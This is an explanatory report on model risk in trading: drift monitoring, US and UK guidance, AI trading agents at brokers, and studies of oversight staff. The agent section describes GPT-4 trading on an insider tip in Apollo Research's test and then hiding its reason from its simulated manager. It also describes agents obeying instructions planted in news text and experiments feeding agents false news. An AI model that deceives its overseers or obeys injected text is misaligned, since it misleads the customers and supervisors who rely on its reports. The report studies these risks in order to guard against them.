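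The firm monitors a model's performance for as long as the model is in use, and retires it when it becomes wrong or redundant. Before renewing a model, the firm can test how much worse its combined forecast would be without that model. Removing a model that copies another would hardly worsen the forecast, so this test might have exposed the 14 models even without a record of the parameters. Retiring a model also means removing its code and everyone's access to it, which Knight never did with its old Power Peg function.

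### A worked example of drift monitoring

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time, caused by changes in the markets or in the model itself. Suppose a model forecasts every day whether each of 400 shares will rise or fall, and it was right 54 percent of the time in testing, or 216 times on an average day. If the forecasts are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 400 × 0.54 × 0.46, or about 10. The firm sets its alert to go off when the model makes fewer than 196 correct forecasts in a day, a threshold two standard deviations below the average.

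The firm also records how often the model agrees with an older one. In testing, they agreed on about 220 of the 400 shares.

| Situation | Correct forecasts | Agreement with older model | Accuracy alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 219 | 224 | No |
| Unlucky day, model unchanged | 193 | 217 | Yes (false alarm) |
| True accuracy has fallen to 52 percent | 207 | 221 | No (missed change) |
| Someone has made the model copy the older one | 218 | 381 | No (missed change) |

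Chance alone will trigger the alert on about 2 percent of days, or five times a year. That is manageable for one model, but a firm with 200 such models would average four false alarms per trading day. Real share prices also tend to move together, which makes forecasts go wrong in groups. False alarms would therefore be more common than calculated here, so a firm should set its threshold from the model's actual record.

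If accuracy falls to 52 percent, the model still gets about 208 forecasts right on an average day. The alert then has only a one in ten chance of triggering each day, so more than half the time it won't trigger in the first week. Averaging accuracy over 20 days makes the fall easier to detect. With the alert set at 52.9 percent, again two standard deviations below normal, the firm would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting the fall once all 20 days came after it. However, using the longer average can delay detection by up to four weeks.

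No accuracy threshold would reliably catch the copied forecasts, because the older model is just as accurate. If the firm were already measuring agreement as well as accuracy, it would catch them on the first day, when the agreement count jumps from about 220 to 381, a rise of 16 standard deviations.

### Models that change faster than anyone can validate them

Critics can object that this routine is too slow for models that learn continuously. If validation takes six weeks and the model retrains every night, the finished report will describe a version that is about 30 trading days old.

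A partial solution is to validate the retraining procedure, including its data, its tests and the conditions under which it rejects a new version. The Federal Reserve's guidance also accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. But this exception is meant for urgent business needs. With nightly retraining it would become permanent, so the firm would have to rely much more heavily on the limits.

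Limits on a model's outputs have the advantage of applying to every version. For example, a firm could prevent any one model from moving a position by more than $2 million a day, and send a new version for review if its forecasts differ too much from the previous version's. If overnight retraining produces a faulty model, these limits cap how much the firm can lose the next day.

These limits are much less useful against a small, persistent error. Spread evenly over 21 months, the $165 million of harm to Two Sigma's clients comes to about $375,000 per trading day, which Knight lost in just over two seconds. A limit tight enough to catch losses of that size would probably interrupt normal trading constantly. A separate limit on each model would also miss several models making the same bet, so the firm would need to limit their combined position and measure how often they agree.

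Small changes can also add up, as ESMA has warned. The PRA expects banks to assess the total effect of automatic recalibrations over a long enough period to tell whether they need to intervene, according to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023).

Retraining also complicates the nightly comparison of parameters, because it is supposed to change many of them. A firm can separate the parameters that the training program sets from those that people choose, such as how closely a new model's forecasts may resemble an existing model's. Only the training program should be able to change the parameters it sets, and the firm should record every training run. The parameters that people choose should stay fixed until someone approves a change.

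### US guidance from 2011 to 2026

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the first comprehensive American guidance on model risk at banks, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance asked banks to ensure that only approved people could change a model's code and to log every change. This principle would have applied directly to a bank with a weakness like Two Sigma's.

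All three regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a handbook for examiners and older guidance on credit-scoring and anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance gives banks more freedom to decide how much work each model needs. It has no equivalent of the 2011 passage on altering code, but it recommends clear policies and effective controls throughout a model's life.

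The regulators also will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if it manages model risk so poorly that this leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The regulators promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of both, but the request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published their own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

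On 4 November the OCC filled part of the federal gap with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include banks' market activities.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system less by its technical sophistication than by the possible consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may therefore pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The simple agent would probably not qualify as a model under SR 26-2.

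The framework also extends the idea of access rights to what a system itself may do. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document which data and systems an agent can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it, both before deployment and after any material change. The wording is permissive because the framework guides examiners and sets no new requirements for banks, though examiners might ask a bank why it ignored the framework.

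### Which firms the guidance covers

SR 26-2 is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also apply to smaller ones with unusually complex or numerous models. The OCC's framework covers only banks that the OCC supervises.

In Britain, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to UK-incorporated banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA had consulted on a wider scope and narrowed it in the final policy, *PS6/23* (2023). Insurers, credit unions and the British branches of foreign banks are excluded, though the PRA suggests that foreign branches and banks without internal model permission may find the principles useful.

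For the firms it covers, SS1/23 is broader than SR 26-2. It applies to models regardless of technology and has no exclusion for generative or agentic AI. It also asks firms to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based algorithms that affect important decisions, even if they do not meet its definition of a model. A named senior manager must be responsible for the whole system, and the board must receive a self-assessment at least once a year.

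Most hedge funds and principal trading firms fall outside both countries' guidance because they are not banks. In Europe and Britain, RTS 6 still requires investment firms to review material changes to their trading algorithms. In the United States, the SEC could act against Two Sigma because investment advisers owe duties to their clients and must have written policies to meet them. A principal trading firm has no such clients, so if a researcher secretly altered one of its models, the firm's owners would bear any loss. The Market Access Rule would still limit the orders that reached an exchange, but those limits don't check whether the orders came from the approved version of the model.

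## AI trading agents, 2025 and 2026: which controls carry over

In 2026 several large brokers began letting customers connect an AI trading agent to a live account. In these agents, a language model or similar AI chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Customers instruct the agent in ordinary English, and can ask it to buy $200 of one company's shares or describe a strategy for it to run overnight. Tyler Capital's software also traded on strategies that no person had designed, but trained staff supervised it, whereas most of the new agents work for people who have no monitoring staff.

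Brokers usually connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in late 2024. The broker offers tools, such as one for reading a balance and another for placing an order, and the agent calls them as a task requires. MCP works with many AI models, so a broker can build one connection and let customers choose the model.

### Who lets agents trade

*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) found that seven of 14 US brokers ran their own MCP servers by November 2026, all launched that year. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May and announced a built-in agent on 29 September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Inskip found the rollout still under way in November.

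Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for Robinhood's earlier, more technical version. According to Roberts, agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and balances as well as trades.

The crypto exchange Coinbase launched a similar service in June, and the German broker Scalable Capital followed, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). IG Australia gave ChatGPT only read access, so the AI could see a customer's positions but could not trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*.

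None of the launches covered in Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, from June, let an agent deposit, withdraw or move a client's money. Coinbase's service, however, lets AI assistants make payments as well as trades, within limits the user sets. Robinhood has a separate banking connection, and InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that customers can choose to approve each card charge by hand. Order limits would not catch money that an agent loses by paying other people.

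It is harder to tell how much financial firms use agents in their own trading. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a survey in which 52 percent of finance firms used agentic AI, but that figure is not specific to trading. In the United States, only 25 percent of the brokers that FINRA oversees have reported using generative AI of any kind, so the two samples evidently differ a lot. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are looking at agents that generate strategies and execute orders, with varying levels of human oversight.

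### Permissions at Interactive Brokers and Robinhood

Interactive Brokers offers two arrangements. In the standard one, the agent drafts an instruction, and the client reviews it and submits the order on the broker's platform. In the other, called Autonomous Trading and launched in October 2026, the agent can place orders without approval, but only inside an "AI Partition", a separate part of the client's account.

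Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* sets out the partition's limits. The client funds the partition with cash and cannot move existing shares into it. The agent may trade eligible stocks and equity options, but it may not borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The broker also slows how quickly the agent can submit orders, much as trading firms' message throttles do.

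To qualify, a client must first approve and submit at least ten of the AI's trades over two weeks. This gives the client some practice, but it is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one trade out of 20 has about a 60 percent chance of making none in ten trades. Interactive Brokers plans to let clients take an eligibility test instead, which would provide no evidence about the agent.

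Robinhood also confines the agent's trades to a dedicated account. The agent can still read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts (Robinhood, *Agentic Trading overview*). It can simulate an order and see any warnings before placing it (Robinhood, *Trading with your agent*). In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a notification of every trade, a live activity feed and a button to disconnect the agent.

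Customers can require the agent to get approval for each trade. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists this as the default for its built-in agent. Inskip found that the setting was off by default for outside agents and had not yet reached all customers.

| Service | Where the agent trades | Approval of each order | Main limit on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Client's account | Required | None documented for agents |
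| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | Separate partition | Not required | Cash in the partition |
| Robinhood, built-in agent | Separate account | On by default | Money in the account |
| Robinhood, outside agent | Separate account | Off by default | Money in the account |
| Webull, software on the customer's computer | Main account | Not required | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order, by default |

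Roberts reported that Robinhood users could restrict how much the agent trades at a time, but Inskip found no order cap that the broker enforces. Roberts may have been describing a setting in the built-in agent, or the amount the customer puts into the account.

A cap on each order and a cap on the whole account protect against different mistakes. Suppose a customer asks an agent to invest $2,000 a month and the agent buys $2,000 of shares every minute. Each order is below Webull's default order cap of $10,000, so in a well-funded main account the agent could spend $120,000 in an hour. In a separate account holding $5,000, it could place two orders before the broker rejected the third.

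### New actions, untrusted text and varying answers

A conventional slicing algorithm follows steps that a programmer wrote. An agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, so its designers can list those tools but not everything it might do with them. In June, Robinhood's documentation listed ten tools, and only the two for placing and cancelling share orders changed anything in the account. By November the agent could also trade options and crypto. Adding a tool gives an agent new ways to go wrong even if the underlying model stays the same.

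Agents also read news, company reports and social media posts, which may be mistaken or dishonest. Some agents may not reliably separate the customer's instructions from text they find while working, so they might follow an instruction contained in a news story. A conventional algorithm can receive bad prices, but it can't be given new instructions this way.

The same request can also produce different actions each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. The clerks who once took telephone orders had this knowledge.

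### Experiments with tips, false news and altered records

In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, pressured it to perform and gave it an insider tip about a merger. The model often traded on the tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its simulated manager. In 2024, researchers at the Bank of Italy asked twelve models to play the head of a financial firm and found large differences in their willingness to misuse customers' assets. Tests of one model are therefore a poor guide to another, which matters when customers can switch models.

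More recently, *TradeTrap* (2025) ran agents in backtests, which replay past market data, and tampered with different parts of the system. When the agents received fabricated news or corrupted output from their tools, they traded more often, concentrated their money in fewer positions and suffered severe losses from their portfolios' peak value. In tests that altered an agent's record of its own state, the worst return was −61 percent. Individual parts of a system could appear to work normally even as the whole failed.

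These results support keeping the official record of positions outside the agent. If an agent treats its holding as zero when it already owns 10,000 shares, it may keep buying, but a position limit that uses the broker's records will still stop it. The results do not show how much of the loss a broker's limits would have prevented, and a backtest cannot show how other traders would have reacted.

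*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 trading schemes from academic research. It found that prices change faster than the agents decide, so the price an agent based its decision on may be out of date when its order arrives. A price tolerance at the broker partly addresses this. The study also warns that agents often process news and order messages without checking where they came from.

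Some systems divide the work among several agents that send one another messages. One may read company accounts, another may read social media, a third may judge the risk and a fourth may place the order. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) presents a framework for studying how manipulated evidence spreads through such systems, and identifies social media as the most exposed source. A small error by one agent can grow as the others reason about its output.

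This is a good reason not to treat a "risk agent" as an independent control. If it gets its market information from an agent that was misled by a false story, it may approve the trade for the same reason the first agent proposed it. Citigroup had a comparable problem in 2021, when its monitoring alerts came from the control that had failed. A fixed position limit applies regardless of how the news is reported.

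### Limits that work without understanding the agent

Maximum order sizes, price tolerances, position limits and message throttles work on an agent's orders much as they do on any others. The software that enforces them needs only data on the order, the account and the market price, whether the order came from a good strategy, a misunderstood sentence or a false news story. A list of permitted securities, which Webull offers, works in the same way.

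For the control to work, all the agent's orders have to pass through it, and the agent must not be able to change its settings. A limit written into the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than $500", is much weaker because the agent has to interpret and obey it. The customer may reasonably include such an instruction, but should also put only $500 in the account.

A loss limit needs more thought because a broker that stops an agent after it has lost $1,000 must still decide whether to sell the remaining positions, which might fall further or recover. Interactive Brokers avoids much of this difficulty by banning borrowing and short sales in its partition, so the client can generally lose no more than the cash placed there.

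A kill switch needs to cancel an agent's open orders as well as disconnect it. At Interactive Brokers, revoking the agent's access stops new orders but does not automatically cancel orders that are pending or partly filled. The same is true under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the built-in agent before its release. A customer who disconnects an agent in a falling market could therefore still buy shares through an earlier order. Orders in the Interactive Brokers partition expire at the end of the day, which limits this risk. A single button that disconnected the agent and cancelled its open orders would be safer, with a separate choice about whether to sell what it had bought.

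Limits on individual accounts also do little about many agents making the same trade. If 150,000 agents each put $2,000 into the same small company's shares, their orders add up to $300 million, although none looks unusual on its own. Finance Magnates found in June that Anthropic's Claude powered nine of ten broker agents. Many brokers accept other models too, so Claude's share of trades may be lower. Still, agents that use the same model and read the same news may well reach similar conclusions. Only a broker, exchange or regulator that adds up orders across accounts would see the pattern.

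### Testing an agent more than once

Testing needs the most change. A conventional algorithm usually produces the same orders when given the same data, so one run of a test case is informative. Suppose an AI agent mishandles a particular instruction in one run out of 200. A firm that ran the test 100 times would miss the fault about 61 percent of the time, and it would need almost 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. If 150,000 customers each gave that instruction once a day, about 750 would experience the fault daily.

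Tests should also include false news, missing prices, contradictory instructions and an incorrect record of the account. In each case, the firm can check whether the agent stops and asks, as well as whether it makes a profit, because an agent that ignored its instructions may still have made money by luck.

A firm's inventory of algorithms normally records the code version, owner and approved settings. For an AI agent, it also has to include the model and its version, the standing instructions, the available tools, the data sources and the accounts the agent can read. A change to any of these can alter how the agent trades. The firm may not control every change, since an outside AI company may update the model. In that case, the firm would need advance notice, or a way to keep using the version it validated until it has tested the new one.

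### Logs of prompts, memory and actions

An investigator needs a conventional algorithm's inputs, code and settings to explain its orders. With an agent, the investigator also needs the customer's request, the text the agent read and each tool it called. FINRA's December 2025 guidance, *GenAI*, suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used.

Robinhood's employee terms cover prompts, outputs, actions and the agent's memory, which the agent builds from the account and earlier conversations. The log should include memory because it affects later decisions. For example, two customers could type the same request and get different trades if one had told the agent a month earlier that they disliked oil companies. These terms are for employee testing, so the records kept for customers may differ.

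When the agent belongs to an outside company, the full record may be split between that company and the broker. The broker sees the tool calls and orders, while the AI company's systems handle the conversation. According to InvestmentNews, Robinhood has said its support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which would help settle disputes. Using the same reference number for the instruction, the tool call and the order would make this comparison much easier.

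An agent's explanation is useful but less reliable than the record of its actions. In Apollo's test, GPT-4 gave its simulated manager a false account of its trade. An investigator should first establish what the agent read and did, then check whether its explanation fits.

### When approval is realistic

Human approval is a strong control if the person understands the order and has time to consider it. Interactive Brokers' standard arrangement comes close to meeting both conditions for a client who makes a few trades a week. The client sees a draft with the order's details and has to submit it on a different system.

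Requiring a person to approve each trade works much less well for frequent trading. Robinhood's employee terms allow automated tasks to run as often as every minute. The regular US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so a task that proposed a trade every minute would need 390 approvals a day. The Citigroup trader, a professional, overrode hundreds of warnings in a single window, and customers with jobs and families are unlikely to read approval requests more carefully. ESMA's 2026 briefing classes such trading as algorithmic even if a person approves every order.

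A confirmation step does not always involve a person. The US broker tastytrade requires a token, valid for 60 seconds, that its system issues after a trial run of the same order. According to the broker's documentation, cited by Inskip, the token proves that nobody altered the order, but not that a person approved it. It is still a useful check against errors between preview and submission.

ipushpull's *Regulation & governance*, a software vendor's commentary on regulators' expectations, distinguishes "human-in-the-loop", where a person approves each step, from "human-on-the-loop", where a person monitors the AI and can step in. A firm could combine them by letting an agent make small trades in familiar shares under supervision, while requiring approval for large orders, new products and changes to its own instructions. That leaves few enough requests for the approver to read them.

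AI trading agents still need someone to supervise them, and Robinhood gives that responsibility to its customers. They must monitor positions and check that the agent works as intended. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents, and warns in its disclosures that agents' strategies may be difficult to stop in real time. Roberts quotes the company's suggestion that customers run an overnight strategy "while you sleep". A sleeping customer cannot respond to a notification and depends entirely on the automatic limits.

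### FINRA, the Bank of England and IOSCO

American regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) says the SEC and FINRA treat firms' obligations as "technology-neutral". In December 2025, FINRA issued guidance warning that agents might exceed a user's intended authority, take steps that are hard to trace or pursue badly designed goals. It asked firms to consider where people should review an agent's work and how to restrict its actions.

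A year later, FINRA's advice was more definite. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported on 7 December that the suggested practices included detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The advice probably concerns agents that brokers use for their own work, because it would otherwise rule out products that several brokers now offer. If so, a broker following it would keep its own supervised agent away from trading systems while giving access to a customer's agent that it does not supervise.

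The Bank of England has focused more on how agents might affect the whole market. According to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial stability, warned in April 2025 that AI models might learn that periods of stress were profitable and help to cause them. The committee did not report that any model had done this.

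A year later, the committee still thought firms had not yet used advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed a risk to the financial system, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank was already simulating AI risks and studying with foreign counterparts how agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

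In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that central banks should adapt before the next surprise tests the financial system. Banking Exchange quotes her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that expecting a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. Firms had told the Bank much the same in February, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* (Jakubowski, 2026). The firms have an interest in lighter approval requirements, but frequent trading does make it hard for a person to approve every action.

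The Bank is also researching kill switches for AI, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). If many firms' agents sell together, each firm's own switch may be too narrow, but shutting off all the agents at once carries the dangers that Brunnermeier described. The authority to use a market-wide switch would need careful limits.

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has been less prescriptive than either. Its May 2026 toolkit, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes as non-binding, helps supervisors examine AI systems, from older machine learning to agents, throughout their life cycle. IOSCO then began reviewing firms' practices in governance, disclosure and record-keeping, with a survey open until 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices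 Review survey* (2026).

FINRA and Breeden disagree less than their language suggests. As FINRA holds, a broker's duty to supervise its business can apply to agents without being reworded, but the usual way of meeting that duty may stop working once agents act too often for people to approve each step. The larger gap concerns customers' own agents. Finance Magnates reported in June that no regulator had written rules specifically for agents trading retail accounts.

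Robinhood says customers alone are responsible for what their agents do, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Adoni thinks regulators are unlikely to leave the whole burden with customers and may introduce "Know Your Agent" checks. Two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman, have sent the SEC 13 questions about such products. They are concerned that brokers could avoid normal investor protections by classifying agents as third-party tools, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* Customers can choose and fund an agent, but only the broker can build a reliable order cap or a button that cancels everything. It therefore makes sense to hold the broker responsible for those controls, even if the customer bears the investment risk.

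## Do monitoring staff change outcomes? The research evidence

European and British rules require firms to have staff monitor their trading algorithms, but individual incidents give mixed evidence on whether this helps. Citigroup's monitoring teams did not stop a mistaken $444 billion basket in 2022, while Tyler Capital's staff shut down trading as soon as they judged that they could no longer supervise it properly. The most relevant larger studies examine banks' chief risk officers, brokers' compliance systems and operational losses of every kind, but none measures what happens when a firm adds or removes staff who monitor its algorithms.

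### What a monitoring team could change

Monitoring staff could affect the share of faults detected, the time it takes to stop wrong orders after the first one, the size of the loss, and the number of false alarms. Improving one of these outcomes can worsen another. If a firm makes its alerts more sensitive, staff may catch more faults but also stop more strategies that are working properly.

Suppose a firm has five faults a year, each costing $50,000 a minute. Without a monitoring team, a trader notices each fault after 15 minutes. With a team, staff stop four of the five after five minutes, but they also halt sound strategies 20 times a year, and each halt costs $40,000.

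| Yearly cost | No team | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Losses from faults | $3.75 million | $1.75 million |
| False alarms | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Salaries and systems | $0 | $1.5 million |
| Total | $3.75 million | $4.05 million |

The team more than halves the losses from faults, yet the firm ends up $300,000 worse off. The result changes if the firm also has one fault every 20 years that costs $10 million a minute, about the rate at which Knight Capital lost money. Stopping that fault ten minutes sooner would save $100 million, or an average of $5 million a year, so the team would easily pay for itself. The value of monitoring may therefore depend mostly on events so rare that most firms never experience one.

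### Powerful risk officers and safer banks

The best-known evidence in favour of oversight staff comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), a study of 72 listed American bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. Together, the 72 companies held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets in 2007.

They scored the strength of each bank's risk function for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the six parts of the score concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

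The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. It was 4.7 percent across the sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. Relative to the sample average, that is a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent instead of 4.7 percent.

That effect is modest, and the estimate could be too high or too low. Cautious banks may take fewer risks and also give their risk officers more power, which would make the officers look more effective than they are. Banks that plan to take large risks may strengthen their risk function first, which would make it look less useful than it is. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with larger derivatives trading operations had higher scores, but banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian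 crisis had lower scores afterwards and did not strengthen their risk functions more than others.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference in culture between banks. Their largest estimate, 13.2 percent, comes from this comparison. The comparison cannot rule out that a bank became more cautious after a bad year, and cut its risks and promoted its risk officer at the same time. Further tests suggested that such changes did not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

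A bigger limitation for trading algorithms is that the outcome is a bank's share price, which reflects its loans, its funding and the economy, and which a runaway algorithm would rarely affect. The score also measures the standing of one executive and one committee. A bank could have a highly paid chief risk officer and nobody watching its order router, or a large monitoring team that reports to someone with little influence.

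### When the law required a risk officer

A change in the law offers a cleaner test because it makes banks fill roles they had not chosen to create. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used a sample of 94 banks to compare those that had to create these roles with those that already had them.

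Risk fell at banks generally after the law passed. To avoid crediting new risk officers with this fall, the researchers subtracted the change at banks that already complied. They found no reduction due to the new roles. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with smaller banks that had no risk committee, and again found no effect.

A later version of the study extended the data to 2018 and tried five measures of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary by the same researchers, reports 120 estimates. Only 3 percent showed a statistically significant fall in risk, 14 percent showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no significant change. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant falls and three significant rises, so the four or so falls are no evidence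 of a benefit. The 17 or so rises are more than chance would suggest, but they are not 17 independent findings because the estimates reuse the same banks.

This is stronger evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of banks that chose their own arrangements, but it is still weak evidence about monitoring staff. A bank can satisfy the law by giving someone a title, and the study could not show whether the new officers were able to stop anything. The two studies are compatible if risk officers make a difference only when they have authority. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest something similar, and cite earlier work in which banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. But cautious banks may simply give their risk officers more authority, without that authority making any difference.

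Appointing a risk officer may encourage risk-taking. Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, examined why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. One suggestion is that the officers favoured these products because they wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk. Another is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Similarly, a trader might check orders less carefully because another team is watching. If that happened often, a monitoring team could catch many errors without making the firm safer.

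### Operational losses and the people who might prevent them

Operational losses are more relevant here than share prices because they include software failures and trading errors. In *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011) examined publicly reported losses from 1980 to 2005 and traced most of them to a breakdown of internal control. The firms that suffered them tended to be younger and more complex, with higher credit risk. Their earlier draft, *The Determinants of Operational Losses* (2008), covered 1,159 losses at 157 firms up to 2003 and suggested that firms short of money were not spending enough on control and oversight.

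The finding about internal control is partly true by definition, so it gives less support for hiring more people than it appears to. Operational losses come largely from failed processes, people and systems, so most of them will involve a control that failed. The data also leave out control failures that caused no loss. At Citigroup, the duplicate-order check was off for four months before a client's order exposed the fault, and a database of losses would record only the day of that order.

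A firm's total headcount is also a weak indicator of monitoring, because larger firms have more people who can make mistakes as well as catch them. In the 2008 draft, losses with internal causes became more frequent as the number of employees grew, though at a slowing rate.

*The Impact of Bank's Internal Governance Mechanism on Operational Loss* found that Turkish deposit banks with adequate staff in their internal control, risk management and internal audit units had smaller operational losses. This is the most direct support for staffing among the bank studies, but the losses came from all of a bank's business. Well-run banks may also both staff these units properly and make fewer mistakes elsewhere.

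Public loss data also omit losses that never become known. Chernobai and colleagues describe the number of recorded losses as the true rate multiplied by the chance that a loss becomes public. Suppose one firm has ten losses a year, each with a 20 percent chance of becoming public, while a better-monitored firm has six, each with a 40 percent chance because its staff investigate and document what went wrong. On average, 2.0 losses a year will become public at the first firm and 2.4 at the second, so the second will look worse even though it has fewer losses.

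The researchers found that most announcements came from regulators, courts and customers, which left firms little room to choose which losses to hide. This argument is reasonable for large losses that hurt outsiders, but weaker for trading errors, where the firm is often the only victim. *Haste Makes Waste*, a study using confidential reports from large American banks to the Federal Reserve, warns that public sources can miss many operational losses, including large ones. The banks in that study lost $258 billion to operational risk, about a fifth of their net income. Supervisors already hold such data, so they are better placed than outside researchers to compare trading losses under different monitoring arrangements.

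### Compliance software and fewer complaints

Firms could spend the money on technology instead of people. In *RegTech*, Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues studied a 2014 rule change that pushed some American brokers to do so. Brokers that hold customers' money and securities had to show that they had adequate internal controls over those assets. Other brokers did not, so the researchers could use them as a comparison group. The data covered 3,317 brokers, according to McCombs School of Business' *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*.

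The affected brokers bought servers and software to combine their records. Their technology budgets rose 24 percent and profits fell 14 percent. The likelihood of a customer complaint or misconduct incident fell by four percentage points. Common incidents include unsuitable investment advice, excessive trading and disputes over commissions, none of which the new rule covered. The researchers think better records and communication tools made it easier to supervise employees.

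This is fairly good evidence that technology can reduce misconduct. But the affected brokers also increased their technology-related compliance jobs by more than 10 percent, so they added people and software together. Charoenwong and colleagues ran further statistical tests to isolate the technology's effect, and the results pointed to the technology as the cause. They also found that when the pandemic sent employees home in 2020, brokers with better technology avoided complaints more successfully. This supports a role for software, because managers could no longer see or overhear their staff, but it does not show that the software would have worked without people to act on what it recorded.

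The benefit was also small compared with the cost. At the smallest brokers, the damages avoided came to less than a tenth of the increase in the technology budget. A monitoring system for trading might do better, since one runaway algorithm can cost far more than a customer complaint, but the study provides no evidence either way.

### How a German rule strengthened compliance officers

A 2013 German law on high-frequency trading changed what compliance staff could demand of traders. From April 2014, firms had to label each order with a number identifying the algorithm that produced it. The rule defined an algorithm as the whole sequence of automated decisions behind an order, and firms needed a new number after every material change to it.

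For *What is an algorithm?* (2016), the sociologist Nathan Coombs interviewed 20 people involved with the rule, including regulators, exchange surveillance staff and compliance officers. Compliance officers said that before the rule, traders often brushed them off and saw no need to explain their algorithms. When German regulators asked for documentation, only some of the largest high-frequency firms, which the regulators put at about a fifth of the market, could explain how their algorithms worked. Some bank trading desks replied that they used an outside supplier's algorithm and did not know exactly what it did.

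The rule gave compliance officers a legal reason to insist on answers. At one firm they began sitting in the trading room and watching traders modify their code. Traders who thought a change was not material had to justify that to the compliance officers. Changes are therefore challenged before the new version trades, when correcting a mistake costs least. This also addresses a weakness the FCA found at some British firms, where compliance staff knew too little to question traders.

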